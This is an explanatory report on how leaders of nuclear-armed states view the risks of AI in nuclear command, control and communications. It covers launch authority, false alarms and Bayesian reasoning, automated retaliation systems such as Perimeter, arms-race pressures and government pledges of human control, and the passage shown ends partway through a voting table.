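# What nuclear decision makers think about the risks of AI, and how to find out

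## Who decides about nuclear weapons, where AI enters, and why their views are hard to know

Nuclear decision makers are the people who can order the use of nuclear weapons, their advisers, those who command the forces or run the warning systems, and those who set the policies and budgets for both. They serve nine states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each state's leaders receive warning of an attack and direct or restrain their forces through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of sensors, communication links, procedures and people. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a technical guide from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, traces automation and artificial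 intelligence (AI) in nuclear operations back decades and predicts that the role of machine learning will grow.

How far that growth goes will depend partly on what decision makers believe about the risks, and outsiders know little about those beliefs. Most of the direct evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of it also comes from people close to nuclear decisions, such as former officials, legislators and specialists, and hardly any comes from the people who would make those decisions.

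### The people who take part

In most of the nine nuclear-armed states, one person has the legal authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The American arrangement is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the president's sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper and finds that the Defense Department's 2024 report on nuclear employment strategy reaffirmed it. The president does not have to consult anyone, and according to *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017), nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order.

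The authority to order a nuclear launch is separate from the physical ability to carry it out, which officers far down the chain of command hold. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) draws this distinction throughout its comparison of procedures in all nine nuclear-armed states. An American president's order goes through a Pentagon command centre, where an officer checks the president's identity with a challenge code. The order then becomes a coded message of about 150 characters. Launching a land-based missile normally takes four officers turning keys in two separate capsules. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea claims to require two people at certain points in the chain.

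The table gives the arrangements as Lewis and Tertrais described them in early 2019. Several entries rest on informed guesswork.

| State | Who can order use | Others with a known or probable part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Defense secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, neither with a veto |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials who authenticate the order; perhaps a group of ministers |
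| France | President | Head of the president's military staff; chief of defence staff |
| China | Central Military Commission, which the president chairs | Perhaps the Politburo Standing Committee |
| India | Prime minister, who chairs a Political Council | National security adviser |
| Pakistan | A committee of civilians and officers, with the prime minister in the chair | Head of the military's Strategic Plans Division |
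| Israel | Prime minister, with at least one other authority | Probably the defence minister |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Perhaps senior generals |

Experts disagree about how widely the authority to use nuclear weapons is shared in some states. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, sees authority concentrated in a single person in practically every nuclear-armed state. Lewis and Tertrais put more weight on the difference between presidential systems (the United States, France, Russia) and parliamentary ones (the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel), where they doubt that one person would decide alone. Russia's arrangements are less clear, and China's even less so. In a 2017 notice, *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority*, the Union of Concerned Scientists judged that Russia's president, defence minister and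 chief of the General Staff would probably all have to sign off. For China, it could point only to a 2004 Chinese military text, which suggests that the Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chair alone, holds the authority. These differences matter for studying beliefs about AI because the view that counts may belong to one person in some states and to a committee in others.

Close advisers come next, and their role is often unclear even in open societies. Some American officials have placed the defense secretary in the chain of command for a nuclear order, but William Perry, a former secretary, has said that the order can bypass the secretary. In India, the prime minister may be unable to release weapons without the national security adviser, who links the political leadership to the forces.

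Commanders carry out orders, but in extreme cases they may have to act without a new one. For such cases, each British prime minister since 1972 has written four "letters of last resort", one for the commander of each missile submarine. Officials have given prime ministers options including retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under allied command.

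Warning officers decide much earlier whether a signal deserves attention. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, analysed a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning that sets out procedures for avoiding errors and managing those that still occur. Although these officers have no authority over nuclear use, they control part of what the leader hears.

Ministers and legislators decide what the system will look like years before any crisis. They fund sensors and software and write the rules for using them, and American legislators have introduced bills to limit the president's authority. There are more of them than there are people in the launch chain, and they are easier to approach, which helps explain why researchers so often study them instead.

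### Three kinds of software

"AI" here covers at least three kinds of software, which fail in different ways. Rule-based automation follows if/then instructions that people wrote in advance. It normally gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can usually trace a mistake to a rule or a faulty sensor. Machine learning finds patterns in examples and applies them to new data, so it can behave in ways its designers did not foresee, particularly when conditions differ from those in the examples. Large language models are machine-learning systems that train on very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can summarise reports or argue for an option, but can also state falsehoods fluently.

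The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) came out of a workshop of 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. According to the paper, the United States uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces and is probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear from public reporting whether NC3 used generative systems, which include language models. Much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

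### NC3 step by step

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space that support the president's authority. Their work falls roughly into six steps: sensing, warning, assessment, advice, decision and transmission. Other states define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, whereas the American definition also includes planning and decision making.

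Sensing is the collection of raw data by satellites, radars and other instruments. Machine learning could pick out missile launchers in satellite images or flag odd readings that a human analyst would miss among thousands of ordinary ones.

At the warning step, software and officers turn those data into an alarm or dismiss them. Rule-based programs already merge data from several American command centres for this purpose. The warning step can produce an alarm without an attack (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). Making a given detector more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Because real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector is good. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector gives one false alarm a year and that a real attack comes once a century. Even if the detector never misses an attack, about 99 of every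 100 alarms will be false. Machine learning might improve the detector, but there is no record of nuclear attacks for it to learn from, so engineers would have to train it on simulations and similar events.

Assessment means interpreting a warning by judging who is acting, why, and what is likely to follow. It also includes the slower work of judging whether a rival is preparing for war. SCSP and CETaS (2025), an American and a British research group, examined how far current AI could make such judgements about geopolitical events. A language model could plausibly process far more reporting than any team of analysts, but it is much harder to check whether it has judged a rival's intentions correctly than whether it has found a launcher in a photograph.

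Decision support, meaning software that sorts, estimates or recommends while a person decides, comes closest to the leader when it gives advice. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who formerly handled arms control at the US National Security Council, said a president might learn from AI that certain targets matter little for the political objective, or that other weapons have already destroyed them. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses, and maintenance among the safest. They thought quick analysis might give the leader more time, but could also push everyone to act sooner. Su and colleagues add that there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train a specialised system, which pushes designers towards general language models whose advice under pressure many experts distrust.

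Governments' pledges of human control address the decision itself, and there is no public evidence that any of the nine states uses AI at that step. But a person can make the decision and still depend on software at every earlier step. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could leave the leader formally free to choose, but only among options that nobody has questioned.

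Transmission carries the order to the forces. AI could help to verify that a message is genuine or to keep communications working while an enemy is disrupting them, and General Anthony Cotton, a commander of US Strategic Command, has spoken of its value for secure communications. Vaddi raised the more awkward possibility that a president might approve one broad option, after which autonomous weapons would find their own targets. A human would then decide much less of what followed, though no American nuclear delivery system works this way today.

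### Perimeter and Petrov

Two Soviet cases recur in almost every discussion of these dangers, and both predate modern machine learning.

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", was a Soviet Cold War system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once the system was activated, its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the communications link to the leadership was dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. According to Lewis and Tertrais, this officer could then send the launch order by emergency communication rockets. They reserve the name "Dead Hand" for a fully automatic version that Soviet planners imagined in the 1980s but never put into service. In both accounts, Perimeter could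 not fire without a further human decision, so it was not an automated launch system in the strict sense. It may still exist in some form.

Chris McGuire, the other former official on the ChinaTalk podcast, attributed Russia's choice to distrust. He said Russian leaders doubted that their officers would carry out an order, especially after a strike on the leadership, while American leaders were confident that theirs would. McGuire is American, and no Russian source in the discussion confirms his account. If he is right, leaders' trust in their officers may influence decisions about automation as much as their views of the technology do.

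The other case is the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a report could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation, and they worry that the next officer in his position might trust the machine. Vaddi is less alarmed, at least about present systems. He argues that nuclear-armed states have since worked to ensure that no single person is in Petrov's position. This one incident cannot settle the disagreement, but it does show that the danger depended on both the system's error and the officer's response, so an assessment of the software alone would have been incomplete.

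### What a view of AI risk consists of

An official who says that AI in nuclear systems is dangerous could mean several things. A usable description of the official's view needs to include how likely they think a failure is, how bad it would be, which AI and whose system they have in mind, and what they would do about it.

Likelihood already hides a chain of separate beliefs. For a false alarm to end in a mistaken launch, officers must pass it on and a leader must act on it. The chance of the whole is a product:

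P(mistaken launch) = P(false alarm) × P(officers pass it on, given the alarm) × P(leader orders a launch, given their report)

If machine learning halved the number of false alarms but officers, trusting the better system, became three times as likely to pass each one on, the chance of a mistaken launch would rise by half, with nothing else changed. Two officials could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about the risk, because only one of them expects officers to question an alarm, as Petrov did.

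Surveys should ask about severity separately, because "very concerned" might describe someone who expects frequent errors that each cause a few minutes of confusion, or someone who expects almost no errors but thinks that one would kill millions. The kind of AI and its place in the chain matter just as much. McGuire thinks that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. A survey with a single item on "AI in NC3" would record his support but not this limit.

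An official's answer can reverse depending on whose system it is. They may trust the tests that their own engineers ran and assume the worst about a rival's. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop heard that China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing AI in nuclear systems, to their own possible detriment. Fear of a rival's AI can then give a country a reason to build more of its own, so the fifth part, the response, does not follow from the other four. Of two equally worried officials, one might favour a ban or slower deployment and the other a larger budget.

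### Why these views are hard to know

Six obstacles stand in the way, and each supplies a test for the surveys, interviews, experiments and games that claim to get around them.

Secrecy limits what officials may say and what researchers can ask. Vaddi called the integration of AI into each country's military "obviously a well-kept secret". People who know the actual systems can rarely discuss them, so those who talk freely may be describing systems they have never seen. The reliability of any piece of evidence therefore depends partly on what the respondents knew and whether they could speak openly about it.

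There are also very few nuclear decision makers. Pakistan's National Command Authority had nine members when Lewis and Tertrais wrote, China's Central Military Commission had seven, and the nuclear subcommittee of Britain's National Security Council included seven ministers. Random sampling is of little use in groups this small, and anonymity is hard to guarantee. Researchers therefore study larger, related groups, so they need to state each time how the people they reached differ from the people who would decide.

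Evidence about leaders' views can become outdated when the leaders change. Theresa May was prime minister when *The Finger on the Button* appeared, and at least four others have held the office since. An interview with one leader may reveal nothing about what the next one thinks. The date of the evidence also matters because AI has changed so much between studies.

Decision makers also have reasons to mislead. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing a launch decision to a machine can make a nuclear threat more believable, because the machine would launch even if the war would be ruinous. A government could therefore gain by exaggerating how much it has automated, while one that wants to look responsible could gain by understating it. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable even with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and an elected official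 who knows this has little to gain from praising nuclear AI in public. Even in a confidential survey, people may give the approved answer instead of the one they believe, which is called social desirability bias. Statements deserve more weight when the speaker loses something by making them.

Some officials may not yet have a view. McGuire recalled proposing in mid-2021, while at the White House, that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department colleagues found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. Vaddi admitted that he could not keep up with a specialist on what AI can and cannot do for his own field, and he thought many nuclear experts couldn't either. Respondents to a survey of national security professionals, summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, complained of a "lack of technical expertise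 among senior officials". People will usually answer a question about an unfamiliar subject, but their answer may change with the wording or the week's news, and there is rarely evidence that a view stays the same across changes in both.

Most of the research covers only two countries, the United States and Britain. The full survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, reached former US under secretaries and retired senior officers. Schwartz and Horowitz ran their experiments on British members of parliament and the British public. Little comparable work exists for the other seven nuclear-armed states, so specialists have to infer what decision makers there think. At the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, some participants thought that national leaders, being older, would trust AI less than their staff do, while others thought leaders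 would trust it more. Participants also suggested that Xi Jinping might depart from his military's favourable view of AI, or might see the subject as a chance to engage with other states without limiting his nuclear build-up.

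## Why leaders' beliefs about AI could change what happens

Two leaders could receive the same alarm from the same software and act differently because only one of them trusts it. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) argued more generally that conflicts can arise from how leaders perceive a situation as well as from the situation itself. He used "misperception" broadly, to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how other states will react.

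Jervis described two opposite ways misperception can lead to war. An aggressive state may underestimate how willing others are to fight, or two states that could have settled their differences may exaggerate each other's hostility, so that each one's defensive measures confirm the other's fears. Threats can deter an aggressor, but they make things worse between two states that only want to be safe. Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it.

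A mistaken belief about AI matters, however, only if correcting it would change someone's decision. Jervis doubted that better mutual understanding would have prevented the Second World War, because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. But he thought leaders might well have held back from the First World War if they had known it would last four years.

### Trust in one's own AI and fear of a rival's

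Leaders who overrate their own weapons may be too ready to use them. Jervis considered military optimism especially dangerous when combined with pessimism about diplomacy, since a state may then strike while it still expects to win. A leader who believed that AI could find all of a rival's nuclear weapons might develop such optimism.

Experts disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, argues that AI may instead help states deceive each other and hide their forces. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also treated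 the question as open in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours.

No peacetime test could settle whether a disarming strike would work. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis raised a similar problem about Cold War calculations of a Soviet attack on American missile silos. The calculations were based on the assumptions that hundreds of missiles would arrive in a coordinated salvo, that they would be as accurate as on test ranges, and that every system would work in wartime. A leader who relied on an AI model of a disarming strike would have to accept similar assumptions.

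Leaders can also overrate a rival's technology. In the 1930s the British feared that Germany would open a war by destroying London from the air, although the German air force existed mainly to support ground troops. According to Jervis, the British overestimated the damage per ton of bombs by a factor of 25, mostly by extrapolating from a few raids in the First World War.

Jervis thought this error lasted because it suited so many people. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the belief that bombing cities was decisive. Those who wanted to appease Hitler could cite the estimate as proof that war would be too destructive, and their opponents could cite it to demand a larger air force. Inflated estimates of a rival's military AI could last for similar reasons, because they would help both agencies that want bigger budgets and campaigners who want a treaty.

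AI is also harder to assess than bombers. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that analysts can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity but cannot know how its models would perform in battle. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) treats this uncertainty as a separate category of nuclear risk, because leaders' choices depend on how they see the military balance. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn concluded that even with modest technical progress, AI could by 2040 weaken strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. They thought this could happen partly because of how adversaries might perceive what AI can do.

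The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real danger. Jervis cites Richard Perle, an American defence official who argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was unsure of Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, the country would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. Perle overlooked the possibility that a peaceful rival would feel threatened and respond. An official who thinks an unnecessary AI system would only waste money makes the same mistake.

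One person can make several of these errors at once. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who wrote the foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, warn that decision makers may treat AI as a war-winning weapon in one field and dismiss it in another. Experience will not necessarily correct these errors, because evidence about how AI would behave in a nuclear war is bound to be ambiguous. Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, particularly when it is ambiguous.

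### How one belief changes the meaning of a warning

Bayes' rule shows how much a single belief can matter. It gives the probability of an attack after a warning, using the probability of an attack beforehand and the system's error rates:

P(attack | warning) = P(warning | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(warning | attack) × P(attack) + P(warning | no attack) × P(no attack)]

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on a given day of a crisis the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99% of attacks. One leader believes that it gives a false alarm on 1 in every 10,000 days without an attack:

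(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.91

Another leader believes that false alarms occur on 1 in every 100 such days:

(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

After the same warning, the trusting leader puts the chance of a real attack at about 91% and the sceptical leader puts it at about 9%, though both have reasoned correctly from what they believe. In a million such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. The trusting leader expects about 100 false alarms alongside those 990 real ones, while the sceptical leader expects nearly 10,000.

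Finding out which of them is right about the system would be hard. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 days, engineers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm. They could run simulations instead, but then the leader would have to trust them.

Beliefs about how many attacks the system misses matter much less here. If the trusting leader thought it detected only half of all attacks, their estimate of the chance that an attack was under way would fall from 91% to about 83%. The leader's view of the rival matters a great deal. If the sceptic thought the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10, the same distrusted alarm would raise it to about 92%. Distrust of the machine therefore offers little protection once a leader expects war. Jervis also feared this expectation because he found it hard to see how a nuclear war could start unless at least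 one side concluded that it was inevitable, and each side's conclusion would depend on what it thought the other believed.

A second warning system could help, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. If such a system had the same error rates and also raised an alarm, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 9% to about 91%. If both systems relied on the same sensors or training data, they could easily make the same mistake, and the second alarm would add little. A leader who did not know this might treat the second alarm as independent confirmation.

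### Tying the leader's hands

Beliefs also determine whether a threat works. A state that can retaliate may not believe a nuclear threat, because carrying it out could be suicidal for the state that made it. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this tactic "tying hands".

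Schwartz and Horowitz apply the idea to automated launch systems, which, once switched on, could launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. Leaders can limit their own ability to back down in other ways, such as threatening in public, putting weapons on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers, but in each case a person must still choose to fire. The prospect of retaliation might deter that person, but it would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore predict that an adversary facing such a system would think nuclear use more likely and be more willing to back down. They found mixed support for this prediction when they tested it on British legislators.

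The argument works only if the adversary's leaders think it at least possible that the system exists, that it is switched on and that nobody will override it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that this would be hard to prove. Governments have a reason to bluff, and they are unlikely to share the source code because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Public statements that put a leader's reputation at stake could make the claim more plausible, as could intelligence reports. Schwartz and Horowitz think the adversary may hesitate even if it sees only a reasonable chance that the system is on.

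Jervis's work suggests how the tactic could fail. In a game of chicken, he argued, war can be avoided as long as either side is still free to back down at the last minute. An automated launch system takes that freedom from the side that installs it, so if both sides install one, neither can back down. The other side may also miss the signal. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, President William McKinley gave a speech that he considered a strong warning to Spain over Cuba. The Spanish were more worried about American aid to Cuban rebels, so they concentrated on other passages and passed quickly over the ones he thought vital. A rival could likewise overlook a government's announcement that it had automated its weapons.

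Schwartz and Horowitz expect leaders to be most tempted to take this risk if they fear a strike that would kill them before they could respond, or a rapid defeat in a conventional war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that weaker states that are losing ground might also be tempted. AI Frontiers considers the idea unrealistic, arguing that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders would be the least willing to do so. The Soviet Perimeter system partly supports both views, since it took launch authority out of the leaders' hands but gave it to an officer rather than a machine.

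### Would automation make nuclear war less likely?

Very few scholars recommend automating the launch decision, but Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand" of its own. The reasoning behind such proposals is that warning times are shrinking, and hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones might destroy a country's leadership or communications before it could respond. If a machine guaranteed retaliation, an enemy would have nothing to gain by striking first. To accept this argument, leaders must believe that a rival might otherwise attempt such a strike and that the rival would expect the machine to retaliate. A government confident that its submarines would survive an attack has much less need for such a machine.

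A more modest hope is that AI could improve early warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that AI, by processing large amounts of data quickly, could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the benefit would be smaller against a country with few nuclear weapons, because there would be less data to process. The benefit depends on how accurate the software is and on whether leaders judge its accuracy correctly. A leader who still thought false alarms were common would discount a correct warning, while one who wrongly believed the software had made them rare would overreact to a false one.

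Pessimists expect automated systems to fail in ways that people will not catch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. A city would not recover from a nuclear strike as the market did from that crash. With machine learning, people also may not understand how a system reached its conclusion. Hackers might try to provoke a war between two of their enemies, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that adversaries could manipulate AI systems through clever inputs.

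The pessimistic case depends on the belief that human checks will be too weak or too slow. An optimist could reply that people make mistakes too, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether machines would make more. Much of the disagreement is about whether an attack that destroys a country's ability to respond seems more likely than a response to an attack that never happened. The historical record supports the pessimists, since there have been several serious false alarms and no surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. An optimist can answer that no such attack has happened because retaliation is certain.

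### Money, battlefield success and the fear of falling behind

Economic interests can also shape leaders' views of AI. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the previous year. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites a single source for the claim that annualized revenue at Anthropic, an American AI company, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A government that counts on this industry for growth has a reason to play down its dangers, much as British officials had reasons to accept the bombing estimates.

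Success in war could have the same effect. AI Frontiers describes how American and Israeli forces used AI to track and sort targets in the 2026 war with Iran, where American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran also used AI for targeting. Leaders who saw these systems work might expect similar results in nuclear operations, but the tasks differ. Forces in a conventional campaign look for moving targets, strike them, check the damage and try again, while nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance.

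Fear of falling behind may push leaders further in the same direction. The US National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future", and the Pentagon issued an AI strategy in 2026. AI Frontiers argues that policymakers tend to see the race as all or nothing. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to its 3,700, or 16% as many, but few leaders would accept having only 16% of a rival's AI capability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) applies the same worry to nuclear deterrence.

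Psychological research suggests why such a fear could make leaders reckless. Jervis cites the finding that most people prefer a certain gain of $10 to a 20% chance of winning $55, but prefer a 20% chance of losing $55 to a certain loss of $10. People tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Leaders who see AI in the nuclear forces as an optional improvement may wait for more tests, but if they see every month of delay as lost ground, they may accept the same system despite its flaws.

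In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes that the risks countries will take with nuclear AI depend on both technological progress and beliefs about that progress. If so, the most dangerous period may come when confidence in AI has grown faster than its reliability.

All this attention could also make leaders more careful. Those who use AI or hear about it every day will see more of its failures. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its symbolic Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026 partly because it feared AI's role in nuclear decisions. Jervis thought even an exaggerated fear of losing control in a crisis could be useful, because it would keep states away from the brink. There is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger among nuclear decision makers.

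### Would competition produce the same result anyway?

Leaders' beliefs about AI may not matter much if competition and short warning times force governments to adopt it regardless. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a three-way competition in which each power is rapidly adding AI to its nuclear infrastructure, while the arms control agreements that once rewarded restraint have largely collapsed. It calls the resulting risks structural. AI Frontiers says that leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response, and that hypersonic weapons, which evade sensors until late in their flight, cut this to less than 10 minutes. A leader with so little time may feel compelled to buy faster software, and one who refuses may be replaced by someone willing to buy it.

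A government that fears a sudden strike can automate its retaliation, or it can make its forces harder to destroy so that it doesn't need to respond quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend the second option. The Soviet Union and the United States threatened each other with similar missiles during the Cold War, yet only the Soviet Union is known to have built a system like Perimeter. If Chris McGuire is right, this was because the two countries' leaders differed in how much they trusted their own officers.

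Leaders' beliefs about their rivals' capabilities also drive competition. In the 1950s, Americans feared first a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap". Neither existed, but according to AI Frontiers, both myths contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nobody can count a rival's AI as analysts eventually counted Soviet missiles, so a leader who feels forced to keep up is responding to an estimate. Jervis concluded more generally that objective analyses of the international system were unlikely to fully explain most wars.

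Short warning times may make prior beliefs more important. Leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to reject them. A president with only a few minutes would have to rely on what he or she already believed about the warning system and the enemy.

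The objection is strongest for sensors, communications and routine analysis, where adoption can proceed through many small purchases that no leader considers. It is weakest for decisions that a few people make themselves, such as whether to permit an automated launch system, how much to check a warning before it reaches the leader, and how to respond once it does. Researchers could test the objection by comparing governments that face similar pressures but hold different views of AI. If those governments adopted the same systems at the same pace, their beliefs would have made little difference. Secrecy about both the systems and the beliefs has so far made that comparison impossible.

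## What governments say, vote for and pay for

The United States, Britain, France and China have said publicly that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable pledge, and there is little evidence of the positions of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Yet when the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control in December 2025, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

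That mismatch makes it hard to infer from the public record what decision makers believe. A government usually runs its position past ministries, lawyers and allies before announcing it, so the position may differ from what the leader thinks. Votes, laws and contracts provide a partial check, because they sometimes require a government to give something up.

### What each state has promised

The Biden administration made the broadest American pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order, towards the warnings and advice that reach the president. The review did not list which actions count as critical, so it is unclear how far the pledge extends.

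Britain had made its own promise a few months earlier, in June 2022. In the policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence said it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however Britain used AI in its strategic systems. "Political" presumably refers to the prime minister and other ministers. That wording is slightly at odds with the letters of last resort, which can leave the decision to a submarine commander, though a person would still make it.

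France made its clearest commitment jointly with the United States and Britain. The three countries told the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This wording is close to the American formula, but refers to "sovereign" decisions instead of the president's.

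In February 2023 the United States included the formula in a draft political declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to endorse, but removed it from the final version in November. One plausible reason is that states that favor abolishing nuclear weapons did not want to endorse a rule for using them. The formula reappeared in the "blueprint for action" from a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 governments endorsed the blueprint, including the United States but not China.

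The United States had been pressing China and Russia to make the same promise. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome similar statements from both. China made its statement on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House account, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was an important step for China, but the wording is narrower than the 2022 formula because it leaves out whatever informs the decision. The absence of the word "informing" may explain why China accepted this text after staying out of the Seoul document two months earlier, though it may have had other reasons for staying out.

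Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. This provision establishes which person has the authority, but does not commit Russia to limiting the role of machines. Hoje Macau's *Encontro* (2026), relaying reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, describes Russia as more wary than China of formal limits on AI in nuclear systems and notes that Russia has not publicly joined the understanding between Beijing and Washington.

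Some Russian officials have found the ambiguity useful. During an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded him of the dangers of the "Dead Hand", the popular name for the Perimeter retaliation system. Trump replied by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. A government that had just promised never to automate a launch would find such a threat harder to make, although Medvedev's post may reveal nothing about how Perimeter works or what he thinks of AI.

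The closest statements from the remaining four states concern authority over nuclear weapons in general. Under India's doctrine of January 2003, nuclear retaliation "can only be authorised by the civilian political leadership", acting through the Nuclear Command Authority. The doctrine long predates concern about language models, and lawyers could disagree about whether it rules out a machine that the civilian leadership had authorised in advance.

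Pakistan has argued for human control of military AI in general, but that is not a pledge about its own nuclear weapons. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that at the UN in October 2026, Pakistan's delegation pointed out that armed forces already used AI to identify targets and warned that, without human control, the technology could make hard problems worse.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. A promise about who would control their use would amount to confirming that it has them, so the lack of one is not evidence of what Israel's leaders think about AI.

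North Korea has come closest to announcing the opposite of a pledge of human control. A law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided beforehand, if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces. This could mean an automated launch system or standing orders for officers to fire without waiting for Kim Jong Un. The second reading seems likelier given North Korea's technology, and the law would serve as a deterrent either way.

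### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the official record. In the resolution, which is not legally binding, the Assembly demanded that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. The operative text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

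*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports how the nuclear-armed states voted and the reasons six of them gave. The table combines this with the statements described above.

| State | Closest public statement | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
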